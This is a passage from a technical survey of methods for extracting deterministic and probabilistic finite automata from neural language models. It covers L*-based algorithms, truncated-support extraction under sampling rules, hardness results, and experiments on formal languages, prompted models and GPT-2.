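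The transformer in the language-model track was much bigger, with eight layers of width 256, and was trained on natural-language data with 33 symbols. Muškardin and colleagues sorted its numerical outputs into 20 intervals and used the intervals as the labels of a Moore machine. The machine had 1,412 states, more than they needed for any other model in the track. Its mean squared error was 28% below the organizers' baseline, whereas on each of the nine recurrent language models they cut the baseline's error by at least 69%. One of those nine was an LSTM trained on the same data, for which a machine with 123 states had almost no error. Architecture may not be the reason for the gap, since the transformer had also learned the data much better, which left more for an automaton to capture. It scored 0.452 on the organizers' measure of next-symbol prediction, and the LSTM scored 0.252.

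## Extracting the set of strings a language model can generate

L* needs a teacher that answers yes or no, but a language model gives every string a probability. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so even nonsense has a positive probability. In *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM*, Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis (2022) note that a language model defines a language only together with a decision rule, and that under plain sampling this language contains nearly all strings.

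### From probabilities to membership

The rules that people use to sample text supply such a decision, because they discard unlikely tokens at each step and draw from the rest:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds $p$.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability.

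*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) lists a model's probabilities for the word after "The battle that ensued": 70.3% for "was", 9.5% for "lasted", 6.2% for "between", 4.5% for "left" and 3.2% for "would". Top-k with $k=4$, top-p with $p=0.9$ and min-p with a fraction of 0.05 all keep the first four. In a sentence about rainbows, the same model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. Top-p and min-p then keep only "light", while top-k also keeps "water" and "sunshine", at 0.1% each.

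Let $C(y)$ be the set of options that the truncation rule keeps after the prefix $y$, including the option to end the string. The truncated support is the set of strings that the model can generate under this rule. It contains $w_1 \cdots w_N$ if $w_{n+1} \in C(w_1 \cdots w_n)$ for every $n < N$ and the option to end is in $C(w_1 \cdots w_N)$. To answer a membership query, one runs the model on the string and checks these conditions. The answer does not include the string's probability, which probabilistic automata retain.

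Truncated support depends on both the model and the truncation rule. Suppose a model over {0, 1} assigns probabilities of 92% to `0`, 5% to `1`, and 3% to ending the string. Top-p with $p=0.9$ keeps only `0`, but min-p with a fraction of 0.05 also keeps `1`, since 5% is above the threshold of 4.6% (0.05 × 92%). A rule can also remove good continuations. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, found that top-p removed every word except "Trump" after a document's opening word "Donald".

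In *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026) extract a DFA for the truncated support. Besides membership, they use next-symbol labels, which record for each prefix which symbols the rule keeps and whether the string may end there. This gives $|\Sigma|+1$ yes-or-no labels per prefix, or $(|\Sigma|+1)(N+1)$ for a string of length $N$. A binary string of length 40 therefore has 123 labels. In the theory, a positive label for a symbol means that some valid string continues with that symbol, but for a model it means only that the rule keeps the symbol. The two meanings coincide if generation always ends eventually.

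These are the same labels as in Adriaensen and Maene's Moore machines, but the missing dead states they found do not matter here. Generation never gets past a forbidden symbol, so the model's predictions after one do not affect the truncated support.

### Learning from valid strings alone

A language model readily produces strings in its truncated support, but there is no natural source of strings outside it. Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) recount in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* that results going back to Gold's 1967 work rule out identifying a language from valid strings alone for all but very restricted families, and that even the regular languages are too broad a family.

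Bhattamishra and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two languages, the set of all binary strings and $1^*$. If the target is $1^*$, every example is a run of ones, which is in both languages. Labelling whether each prefix is a member does not help, because every prefix of a run of ones is also in both. Labelling which symbols can come next separates the languages with a single example, even the empty string, because `0` can start a binary string but not a string in $1^*$.

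The same holds for any two different minimal DFAs, provided the target language is not empty. Take a string $z$ on which the hypothesis and the target disagree. If $z$ is in the target language, it is a valid string whose own label exposes the disagreement. Otherwise the hypothesis accepts $z$ and the target rejects it. If the target can still reach an accepting state after reading $z$, some extension of $z$ is valid, and its membership label at the prefix $z$ exposes the disagreement. If it cannot, the target entered its dead state somewhere along $z$. The prefix just before that point has a valid completion, and on this completed string, at that prefix, the target forbids the next symbol of $z$ while the hypothesis permits it. So a valid string always exposes the difference, and a finite set of labelled valid strings is enough to identify the target among all DFAs with at most $n$ states.

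Next-symbol labels give a learner more information than it needs. With an alphabet of size $k$, they attach one of $2^{k+1}$ combinations to each prefix. Charikar and colleagues prove that annotations with $k+1$ different symbols suffice for any countable collection of languages, and that two symbols suffice for infinite regular languages. However, those annotations have to be designed for each language, while next-symbol labels can be read directly from a language model's predictions.

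### Two hardness results

Even when a set of examples determines the answer, the answer may be very hard to compute. The usual standard is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which requires the learner to work in polynomial time from random labelled examples and, for every distribution, find with high probability a hypothesis that is wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of strings. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1994 that learning DFAs from ordinary labelled examples is as hard as breaking cryptosystems such as RSA.

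Next-symbol labels help greatly for some problems. Suppose a binary string of length $N$ is valid if certain positions hold prescribed values, such as a 1 in second place and a 0 in fourth. A single valid string with these labels reveals the whole rule, because the labels permit exactly one symbol at each prescribed position and both symbols elsewhere.

Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that next-symbol labels do not make DFAs in general easy to learn. Their reduction takes an unknown language of strings of length $N$ and pads every string by one symbol. In the new language, $u1$ is valid for every $u$ of length $N$, and $u0$ is valid only if $u$ was in the original language. Before the end of $u$, both symbols may follow and the string may not end. After $u$, a `1` may follow, and a `0` may follow only if $u$ was in the original language. Only the label for this `0` depends on the original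 language, so an ordinary labelled example $(u, \text{yes or no})$ is enough to write out all the labels for the valid string $u1$. A fast learner for next-symbol labels would have to predict that label, which would solve the original problem. The padding adds at most $N+1$ states.

The result covers learners whose output is not a DFA, including neural networks, but it is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often learning fails in practice. It also contradicts a 2023 claim by Bhattamishra, Phil Blunsom and Kanade that polynomial-time learning was feasible with these labels. They withdrew that claim in *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*.

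The second result is that learning from membership queries can require very many queries, even when every answer includes all the next-symbol labels of the queried string. One example is the language of binary strings that end in a secret suffix of length 40. Appending the suffix to any prefix gives a valid string, so both symbols are always permitted and only the membership labels carry information. A query of length 1,000 tests at most 961 of the roughly one trillion possible suffixes. In the worst case, a learner needs more than a billion such queries to find a DFA with 41 states.

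A single string generated by a language model for this language would reveal the secret, because the string would end with the secret. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore let the learner have the model generate strings.

### Extending L*

Their algorithm, $L^*_{\text{nsp}}$, keeps the membership queries of L* and replaces the equivalence query with a sample of the model's own output:

1. Generate $m$ strings from the model under the sampling rule, and record the next-symbol labels at every prefix.
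2. Build a hypothesis by membership queries, as in plain L*.
3. Compare the labels that the hypothesis implies with the model's labels on all $m$ strings. Stop if they agree everywhere.
4. Otherwise, take the first prefix $y$ at which they disagree and turn the disagreement into a string that the hypothesis and the model classify differently. Update the hypothesis as L* would for any counterexample, and return to step 3.

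If the disagreement is about whether the string may end at $y$, then $y$ itself is the counterexample. Finding a counterexample is harder when the disagreement is about whether a symbol $\sigma$ may follow $y$, because L* can only use whole strings.

Suppose first that the model forbids $\sigma$ and the hypothesis permits it. Then the hypothesis has a path from its state after $y\sigma$ to an accepting state, and a breadth-first search finds the shortest such path, labeled by a string $s$. The hypothesis accepts $y\sigma s$, but the model cannot generate it because the model cannot generate any string that begins with $y\sigma$.

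This happens with $(01)^*$, for which L* first proposes a two-state machine that wrongly accepts `11`. That machine has no dead state, so it permits both symbols everywhere, whereas a model that has learned the language forbids `1` at the start. From the state that the machine reaches after `1`, the shortest path to acceptance is another `1`. The algorithm therefore finds `11`, the counterexample that plain L* needed from its teacher. Any generated string would have led the algorithm to this counterexample.

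In the opposite case, the model permits $\sigma$ and the hypothesis forbids it. The hypothesis then has no accepting path to search, and finding a valid completion by membership queries could take exponentially long, as the suffix languages show. The algorithm therefore uses the model to extend $y\sigma$ until the string can end. The model can generate the resulting string, but the hypothesis rejects it.

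The mirror-image language $(10)^*$ needs this second kind of repair. If L* tries the symbol `0` first, it makes `0` its second state. The string `1` is rejected, as are `0` and all the extensions of `0` tested so far, so the hypothesis sends both symbols to a dead state and accepts only the empty string. But the model allows `1` as the first symbol. When prompted with `1`, it generates `0`, and the counterexample `10` leads L* to the missing third state.

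As in plain L*, if the minimal DFA for the truncated support has $n$ states, the algorithm stops after at most $n$ repairs.

If the truncated support is regular, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the extracted DFA gets every label right on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the strings the model generates. The running time is polynomial in $n$, $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the length of the longest generated string. A sample size $m$ proportional to $(n \log n + \log 1/\delta)/\epsilon$ is enough, because an inaccurate DFA is unlikely to match every label in a large random sample and the number of DFAs with at most $n$ states is limited.

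This guarantee uses the language model's own distribution, which is the obvious choice for studying what the model will generate. Someone who tests a classifier on random strings has to choose a distribution over invalid strings, and that choice is largely arbitrary. The guarantee provides little assurance about strings that the model could generate but almost never does.

The error measure is also strict because a single wrong label makes the whole string count as wrong. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that a laxer measure can hide errors. Their example is a game where players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a model that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, proposes a legal move in more than 99% of states. If all labels of a complete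 game are scored together, the same model fails every game because it still permits columns that are full.

### Recovering known languages

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested the algorithm on eleven regular languages whose minimal DFAs have between 2 and 86 states. These were six of the Tomita languages (all but the trivial $1^*$), Parity, and four bounded Dyck languages, written Dyck-$(n,k)$, with $n$ types of bracket and a maximum nesting depth of $k$. For each language, they trained a transformer with eight layers of width 512 to predict the next token. They then generated strings of up to 80 symbols using min-p sampling with a fraction of 0.05, and ran the extraction ten times for each sample size from 1 to 1,000 strings.

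Extraction from well-trained models of the Tomita languages recovered the target DFA, often within a second. The table shows the average number of states extracted for the bracket languages and Parity.

| Language | States in target | From 10 strings | From 100 strings | From 1,000 strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(2,2) | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Dyck-(2,4) | 32 | 21.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Dyck-(3,3) | 41 | 32.5 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
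| Dyck-(4,3) | 86 | 37.4 | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| Parity | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 18.3 |

A hundred strings were thus nearly always enough for the bracket languages, and the record of repairs explains why. For Dyck-(4,3), the algorithm made 84 repairs from 1,000 strings. In 83 of them, the model permitted a symbol that the hypothesis forbade, and in the other it forbade a symbol that the hypothesis permitted. Each of the four bracket languages had exactly one such exception. Presumably this repair separates the dead state from the others. After that, the hypothesis mistakes each undiscovered nesting of brackets for the dead state, because none of the suffixes tried so far closes those brackets correctly, so the model has to supply one that does.

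To measure how much the labels helped, Bhattamishra and colleagues also ran plain L* with samples instead of equivalence queries. They drew strings from the model without truncation and marked each as inside or outside the truncated support, and about 99.5% were inside. On Dyck-(2,2), Dyck-(2,4) and Dyck-(4,3), plain L* failed to recover the target even with 1,000 strings. On the small Tomita languages, where one counterexample is often enough, the two algorithms did about equally well.

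The comparison isolates the value of the labels, as intended, but it gives plain L* a weak search for counterexamples. A generator guided by the hypothesis, like the one Muškardin used on recurrent networks, might have narrowed the gap.

### Strings the model wrongly permits

Parity is the exception in the table because the transformer had not learned it perfectly. The generated strings did not reveal this, since all 1,000 that Bhattamishra and colleagues generated had an odd number of ones. The labels contained more evidence because they show every continuation the model would have allowed at each position, while a generated string shows only one. The labels also reveal valid continuations that the model wrongly forbids, which can never appear in generated text.

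In one run, the algorithm used these labels to build a DFA with 26 states within ten seconds. To list the strings on which this DFA differs from Parity, the researchers built a product automaton, which runs the extracted DFA and a Parity DFA on the same string. Its states are pairs $(p, q)$, with $p$ from the extracted DFA and $q$ from the Parity DFA. It accepts a string when exactly one of the two DFAs does, so it accepts the symmetric difference of their languages. A breadth-first search lists these strings from the shortest upwards, and it found 1,000 in 16 seconds. When the researchers ran the transformer on them, it misclassified 987. It classified the other 13 correctly, so on those the extracted DFA had failed to match the transformer.

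They did the same with imperfectly trained models of three other languages, which had also generated only correct strings. Each string in the table is invalid, but the model can generate it.

| Language | States in target | States extracted | String wrongly permitted | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 26 | `00100000000010` | two ones |
| Dyck-(2,2) | 8 | 189 | `()[]()()()[]()[]]` | surplus `]` at the end |
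| Dyck-(3,3) | 41 | 87 | `{{()[][][]}(){}` | first `{` never closed |
| Tomita 5 | 4 | 28 | `01100110010101011010101001` | 13 zeros and 13 ones |

The Parity model also excludes valid strings. For example, it does not allow `0010000000000` to end, although a string with a single one is valid. Longer training removed the errors for the other languages, and Bhattamishra and colleagues suspect that a larger transformer trained for longer would do better on Parity too.

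Finding such errors still depends on the sample. With 10 or 100 strings, every run on Parity returned the two-state Parity machine. With 1,000, the published averages imply that seven of ten runs found a disagreement, so about one generated string in 800 has a label that shows the two-state machine is wrong. That machine would therefore satisfy the guarantee at $\epsilon = 1\%$, even though an automaton for the model's truncated support needs at least 26 states. Adriaensen and Maene's extraction made the same kind of error on Parity, but $L^*_{\text{nsp}}$ comes with a bound on how often the remaining errors appear in the model's output.

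### Prompted language models

Bhattamishra and colleagues also applied the algorithm to two general-purpose language models from Meta, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both read text byte by byte. Most language models use longer tokens, so one string can correspond to several token sequences. Kuchnik and colleagues counted four for the word "The" in GPT-2 and found that about 3% of the texts GPT-2 generated without a prompt used a non-standard sequence. An automaton over such tokens describes token sequences, and the model may treat two sequences differently even when they spell the same text.

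Each prompt described a regular language and gave examples, and the researchers restricted the output to the language's symbols and a newline that ended the string. They extracted a DFA from 100 strings, using top-p with $p=0.9$, and tested it on 1,000 new ones. The table gives the extracted DFA's fidelity, which is the percentage of new strings on which all its labels matched the model's. For comparison, it also gives the fidelity of the DFA for the prompt's language.

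| Language | 1B: states | 1B: fidelity | 1B: fidelity of target | 7B: states | 7B: fidelity | 7B: fidelity of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 2 | 10 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Tomita 4 | 7 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 35 | 99.6 | 0.0 |
| Tomita 7 | 61 | 99.8 | 72.1 | 128 | 96.4 | 76.6 |
| Parity | 31 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 39 | 98.1 | 2.7 |
| Dyck-(1,4) | 53 | 94.0 | 22.9 | 99 | 97.8 | 73.3 |

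The extracted machines describe the models far better than the target machines do in every case but one. However, a small difference can produce a fidelity of zero. For Tomita 2, the 1B model's DFA differs from the target on only two strings, yet the target's labels were wrong on every test string, probably because the difference affects a label near the beginning that all the strings share.

The researchers again used product automata to list errors. They checked the listed strings against the models and confirmed between 83% and 100% of them. The lowest rates were for Dyck-(1,4), where many of the listed strings were longer than those in the sample.

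A product of the two models' DFAs shows where the models differ. The smaller model tends to allow invalid strings, such as `((())`, which leaves a bracket open, while the larger one tends to exclude valid strings, such as `00000` in $0^*1^*0^*1^*$. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe the 7B model as overly conservative, but the sampling rule may partly explain this. Top-p sampling with $p=0.9$ removes a valid option whenever more probable options together exceed 90%, even if the option's own probability is not negligible. For the smaller model on Tomita 2, raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.95 increased the number of erroneous strings from two to more than 500.

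The method failed on Dyck-(2,4), which adds a second type of bracket. Fewer than 30% of the strings that the 7B model generated were valid, compared with over 90% for Dyck-(1,4). The algorithm went beyond 1,000 states without finding a DFA that fitted its 100 strings, and an intermediate machine with about 384 states had a fidelity of about 64%.

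## Extracting probabilistic automata from language models

A DFA for the truncated support treats a continuation that the model would choose 90% of the time and one that it would choose 6% of the time as equally permissible. A probabilistic automaton (PDFA) keeps these numbers. It has states, a start state $q_0$ and a transition function, as a DFA does, but each state $q$ holds a probability distribution $\pi(q)$ over the next symbol, including the option to end the string. If reading $\sigma_1 \cdots \sigma_n$ takes the automaton through the states $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_n$, the probability of the string is

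$$P(\sigma_1 \cdots \sigma_n) = \pi(q_0)(\sigma_1)\,\pi(q_1)(\sigma_2) \cdots \pi(q_{n-1})(\sigma_n)\,\pi(q_n)(\text{end}).$$

*Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a probabilistic automaton with two states and the single symbol `a`. The start state always produces an `a` and moves to the second state, which produces another `a` or ends the string, each with probability ½. The string `aaa` therefore has probability 1 × ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛.

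Each prefix leads to exactly one state, so one can look up the PDFA's prediction after any prefix and compare it with the language model's. (A weighted automaton, whose state is a vector, needs a matrix multiplication for every symbol.) To extract a PDFA, one has to decide which prefixes lead to the same state. Write $\mathcal{M}(u)$ for the model's next-symbol distribution after the prefix $u$. Two prefixes $u$ and $v$ may share a state if

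$$\mathcal{M}(uw) = \mathcal{M}(vw) \quad \text{for every string } w .$$

For $u$ and $v$ to share a state, the model must make the same predictions after both strings and after any continuation appended to both. A minimal DFA has the same requirement for acceptance. In the example, `a` and `aa` share a state, while the empty string needs its own.

### Whole-string probabilities

*An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues, 2024) adapts L* to this setting with as few changes as possible. A membership query now returns the weight of a whole string, such as its probability. In the example, the row of `a` has the entries ½ and ¼ in the columns for the empty suffix and the suffix `a`, and the row of `aa` has ¼ and ⅛. The second row is half the first because a string is half as likely to begin with `aa` as with `a`. The algorithm therefore treats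 rows as equal if one is a constant multiple of the other. The row of the empty string, with entries 0 and ½, is not a multiple of either row, so it becomes a separate state. The algorithm uses the ratios between rows to set the transition weights.

The algorithm returns a minimal deterministic automaton in time at most proportional to $N^5 M^2 |\Sigma|^2$, where $N$ is the number of states and $M$ is the length of the longest counterexample. It needs division but not subtraction, so it also covers kinds of weights that methods based on linear equations cannot handle. It assumes exact weights, a correct answer to every equivalence query, and a target that some deterministic weighted automaton generates. Not all weighted regular languages meet this last condition. Pasti and colleagues prove these results but report no experiments. A trained network would violate the assumptions almost immediately,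 since a difference in the sixth decimal place can stop one row from being a multiple of another.

Baumgartner and Verwer (2024), in *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries*, also start from whole-string probabilities but allow for error. Their algorithm is meant for cases where one can obtain the probability of a complete string but not the model's next-symbol distribution. The probability of `a` after a prefix $x$ is the total probability of all strings that begin with $xa$, divided by the total for all strings that begin with $x$. The algorithm estimates these totals from the strings it has queried so far, which it arranges in a tree, and the estimates improve as the tree grows. It then merges nodes as long as no queried string's probability changes by more than a bound $\mu$. For an equivalence query, it tests 10,000 random strings.

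They tried this on the ten language models of the TAYSIR competition with $\mu = 0.0001$. The resulting PDFAs had between 10 and 91 states, compared with 55 to 1,412 for the winning team's machines. On every model, the PDFA's mean squared error was at least about four times that of the winners' machine. On the only transformer, a PDFA with 38 states had about 170 times the error of the winners' 1,412-state machine.

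Baumgartner and Verwer consider these errors very low and conclude that a few states model the languages well. That conclusion is doubtful because the probabilities of whole strings are tiny. With the transformer's 33 symbols, there are 35,937 strings of length three, and their average probability is below 0.00003. An automaton that assigned probability zero to all of them would be within $\mu$ of the true probability for most. The extracted automata may be small because the test hardly constrains them on longer strings.

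Also, querying the probabilities of finite strings cannot always determine a PDFA's next-symbol predictions, however many queries are made. Mayr and colleagues describe two PDFAs that give every finite string the same probability but make different next-symbol predictions. Both assign most of their probability to generation that never ends, which the probabilities of finite strings do not describe.

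### A tolerance between distributions

In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) fill the L* table with conditional probabilities because these need not shrink as the string grows, unlike the probabilities of whole strings. The cell for prefix $p$ and suffix $s$ holds the probability of the last symbol of $ps$ given everything before it. They treat two rows as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance $t$, often 0.1. They need this tolerance because a recurrent network can reach an unbounded number of hidden vectors, each with a slightly different prediction.

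The difficulty is that this relation is not transitive. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, show it with three distributions over the symbol `a` and the end of the string, and a tolerance of 0.15:

| Distribution | Probability of `a` | Probability of ending |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.4 |

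Distributions X and Y differ by 0.1, as do Y and Z, so both pairs count as equal. But X and Z differ by 0.2, so they don't count as equal. Y can be grouped with X or Z but not both, and nothing in the data favors either choice. Carrasco and colleagues build an automaton from these distributions. It has three states if Y is grouped with X and two if Y is grouped with Z.

To resolve such cases, Weiss and colleagues form rough clusters of similar prefixes and split any cluster whose members move to different clusters on the same symbol. They then split clusters until all members of each cluster are within the tolerance of each other. Finally, they repeat the first kind of split, because the second may have made the automaton non-deterministic again. The result is always a valid PDFA, and its predictions are within $t$ of the model's on every prefix in the table, even if the user stops the algorithm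 early. However, it may have more states than necessary.

A learner that groups prefixes with similar futures can also miss a small automaton that approximates the model well. In one instance of a construction by Carrasco and colleagues, a language model over the single symbol `a` gives another `a` a probability of 0.4 after 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on symbols, with ever longer gaps, and 0.6 everywhere else. A PDFA with one state and a probability of 0.5 is within 0.1 of this model everywhere. Yet a learner that only groups prefixes whose futures stay within 0.15 of each other needs infinitely many groups, so it cannot find this automaton. For example, the model makes the same prediction after one symbol and after three, but two symbols later the prefixes have lengths 3 and 5, where the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The widening gaps produce such a separation for every pair of these positions.

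The tolerance worked well on small languages. Weiss and colleagues extracted PDFAs from LSTMs and compared them with n-gram models, which predict the next symbol from the last few symbols. An n-gram model is also a PDFA, with the recent symbols as its state. The table gives some of their results. An error is a prefix after which the extracted model's most probable next symbol differs from the LSTM's. The first language cycles through nine states, and the others come from SPiCe, a competition in next-symbol prediction.

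| Language | Symbols | States in PDFA | PDFA errors | n-gram errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-state cycle | 2 | 9 | 0.0% | 12.9% |
| SPiCe 2 | 10 | 962 | 8.0% | 27.8% |
| SPiCe 4 | 33 | 4,999 | 30.1% | 9.9% |
| SPiCe 14 | 27 | 4,999 | 44.2% | 7.9% |
| SPiCe 6 | 60 | 5,000 | 59.3% | 28.5% |

The algorithm recovered the exact structure of the nine-state cycle, which requires remembering the whole string, something no n-gram model can do. On six SPiCe languages with 11 to 60 symbols, n-gram models did much better than the algorithm. The comparison was uneven, since the L* table could hold only 5,000 prefixes while the n-gram models had about 45,000 to 187,000 entries. But the n-gram models were easy to build, and the extraction reached its limit without passing an equivalence query.

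The right tolerance depends on the size of the alphabet. For SPiCe 1, which has 20 symbols, a tolerance of 0.1 led the algorithm to accept an automaton with one state and a 37.6% error rate. The average probability of a symbol is about 0.05, so a tolerance of 0.1 hides most differences between probabilities. Halving the tolerance and dropping the cutoffs for rare strings gave an automaton with 152 states and a 9.3% error rate.

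Weiss and colleagues point out that the algorithm would also run on a transformer because it doesn't use the model's internals. They add, however, that for transformers "the analogy to PDFAs breaks down", referring to the analogy between a PDFA's states and a recurrent network's hidden vectors.

### Classes of distributions

Mayr, Yovine and their coauthors in Uruguay replaced the tolerance by a division of all distributions into fixed classes. Two distributions either belong to the same class or they don't, so the relation is transitive and no clustering is necessary. They began with quantized probabilities in 2022. Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023), in *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models*, extended the method to any such division and tried several on LSTM and transformer language models. The main options are:

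| Rule | Two distributions match if | Transitive |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance $t$ | no symbol's probability differs by more than $t$ | no |
| Quantization $\kappa$ | each symbol's probability is in the same one of $\kappa$ equal intervals | yes |
| Top-$r$ | they have the same $r$ most probable symbols | yes |
| Rank-$r$ | they have the same $r$ most probable symbols in the same order | yes |
| Support | the same symbols have positive probability | yes |

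Top-1 classes suffice when only the most likely symbol matters, but they ignore the model's confidence. Quantization retains approximate probabilities. If two distributions match under quantization with $\kappa$ intervals, they also match under a tolerance of $1/\kappa$, so quantization can serve as a stricter, transitive substitute for the tolerance.

With classes, L* regains the guarantee it has for DFAs. Carrasco and colleagues prove that if some PDFA's distribution falls in the same class as the language model's after every prefix, the algorithm stops and returns the smallest such automaton, provided it gets correct answers to its equivalence queries. The choice of classes also determines which models can be learned. With $\kappa = 3$, the model with the widening gaps needs only one state, because 0.4 and 0.6 both lie between ⅓ and ⅔. With $\kappa = 10$, they fall into different intervals,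 no finite automaton matches the model, and the algorithm would never finish.

Quantization is still arbitrary, but it fixes the arbitrary choice in advance. Weiss and colleagues had considered it and thought it might be too harsh at the edges of the intervals. With $\kappa = 10$, the probabilities 0.401 and 0.499 match, but 0.499 and 0.501 do not. If the correct probability is ½, a well-trained network will output numbers slightly above and below it. Because ½ is an edge for every even $\kappa$, the learner may then create separate states for differences that are only noise. An odd $\kappa$ avoids the edge at ½, but other edges remain.

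### A learning tree that skips impossible strings

Grouping distributions into classes also allows a faster data structure than the L* table, in which many cells do not help tell states apart. QuaNT, the learner by Mayr and colleagues, builds a tree. Each leaf is a state and stores one prefix that leads to it. Each inner node holds a suffix, and each of its branches corresponds to a class of distributions.

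To find the state for a new string $s$, the algorithm starts at the root, which holds the empty suffix. It queries the model for the distribution after $s$ and follows the branch for that distribution's class. If the branch leads to another inner node, with suffix $d$, the algorithm queries the distribution after $sd$, and continues this way until it reaches a leaf. If a node has no branch for the class it finds, $s$ becomes a new state.

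In one of their examples, with $\kappa = 10$, the states have the prefixes $\varepsilon$, `0`, `1` and `10`. The tree's root separates three classes. In the first, the string cannot end and the two symbols are equally likely. In the other two, the string ends with probability 0.1. One of these gives `0` probability 0.6 and `1` probability 0.3, and the other swaps these values. The states for `0` and `10` have the same distribution, so their branch leads to a second node with the suffix `1`. This node separates them because the predictions after `01` and `101` belong to different classes. Placing a string in this tree takes at most two queries.

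When the hypothesis is wrong on some string, the algorithm follows that string through the hypothesis and the tree until they first give different states. The prefix just before that point must belong to a new state. The algorithm replaces the old leaf with a node for a longer suffix, made of the next symbol followed by a suffix already in the tree, and puts the old and new states below it.

On randomly generated PDFAs with about 300 states, QuaNT was around 60 times faster than a table-based learner that uses a tolerance, and both recovered the targets perfectly. Because the targets were automata, the comparison measures speed under ideal conditions.

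*Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) adapts the tree to models that give some symbols a probability of exactly zero, as happens under top-k sampling or any rule that forces the output into a fixed format. A network still returns a distribution for prefixes it could never have generated. A learner that requires agreement after every continuation will compare these meaningless predictions and may create states to account for them.

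Their algorithm, Omit-Zero, uses a weaker condition. Two possible prefixes share a state if their distributions are in the same class after every continuation that is possible for both. Suppose two states both permit only `a` and make the same predictions after any number of `a`s, but the forbidden symbol `b` would lead from them to different states. Omit-Zero merges the two, while QuaNT keeps them separate. Omit-Zero's condition requires that distributions in the same class give zero probability to the same symbols.

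The tree changes in three ways:

1. Only strings that the model can generate become leaves.
2. The algorithm looks for a successor state only for symbols with positive probability. All other symbols lead to one undefined state, which it does not explore.
3. It draws test strings by a random walk through the hypothesis, so that every test string is possible under the hypothesis. When it finds a disagreement, it uses the first prefix at which the two distributions are in different classes. They matched at every earlier position, including in which symbols were possible, so the model can generate this prefix as well.

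On random PDFAs with about 1,000 states, ten symbols and mostly zero probabilities, Omit-Zero was about 24 times faster than QuaNT. It was about three times faster than a version of QuaNT that filtered out impossible strings only when it queried them.

Removing symbols can prevent generation from ending, and an extracted PDFA makes this visible. Carrasco and colleagues give an automaton in which 70% of strings begin with `b` and then end with probability 0.2 at each step. After that first `b`, the symbols `a` and `b` are both more probable than ending, so top-2 sampling removes the option to end and generation never stops in 70% of cases.

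### Case studies with GPT-2

The researchers applied Omit-Zero to GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. To extract an automaton for only part of its output, they combined the model with a guiding automaton, which specifies the symbols that may come next at each point. This replaces GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens with a short list, which greatly reduces the computation needed for extraction.

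The guide's symbols can be whole words or phrases. The tokenizer converts each symbol into one or more GPT-2 tokens, and the symbol's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The combined model then discards every symbol that the guide forbids, may apply a rule such as top-2, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Omit-Zero queries this combined model, so the resulting PDFA describes GPT-2 together with the guide, the sampling rule and the tokenizer.

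The first case study tested for gender bias, using a pattern that Kuchnik and colleagues introduced. The guide allowed "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in", followed by one of ten fields such as medicine, art, math, engineering or business. The researchers kept the two most probable fields and ran the extraction with two tokenizer settings. One setting puts a space before each word, which makes "medicine" a single token. Without the space, it becomes three tokens, "med", "ic" and "ine".

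| Sentence | With a leading space | Without a leading space |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 57%, engineering 43% | art 72%, math 28% |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 65%, business 35% | art 80%, engineering 20% |

The setting changes the result more than the gender does. With the space, engineering is among the top two fields only for the man, and without it, only for the woman. The version without the space is probably less meaningful, because it seems to run the words together, as in "trained inmedicine", which GPT-2 would rarely have seen in training. Multiplying the probabilities of several tokens also tends to favor short words such as "art".

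Even with the space, this is weak evidence of bias. The test used only one sentence pattern, and top-2 leaves out the other eight fields, so business may have been a close third for the man. The test also didn't really need a PDFA, because one can compute the probabilities of ten fields after two fixed sentences directly from GPT-2. An automaton becomes useful when there are too many permitted strings to list.

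In the second case study, GPT-2 had to generate decimal numbers between 0 and 1, and the researchers tested whether numbers drawn from the extracted PDFA have the same distribution as numbers drawn from the model. They used quantization with $\kappa = 100$. In the first version, the guide permitted only the ten digits, and extraction was limited to 30 seconds. They then drew 10,000 numbers and compared the samples with statistical tests. A small p-value means that samples this different would be unlikely if the two distributions were the same.

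In the second version, the guide permitted all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, many of which stand for several digits. The time limit was 300 seconds. The chi-squared tests divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and compare the counts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests compare the cumulative distributions without bins.

| Test | p-value, ten digits | p-value, 994 numeric tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, 10 bins | 0.64 | 0.76 |
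| Chi-squared, 20 bins | 0.49 | extremely small |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, values | 0.86 | extremely small |
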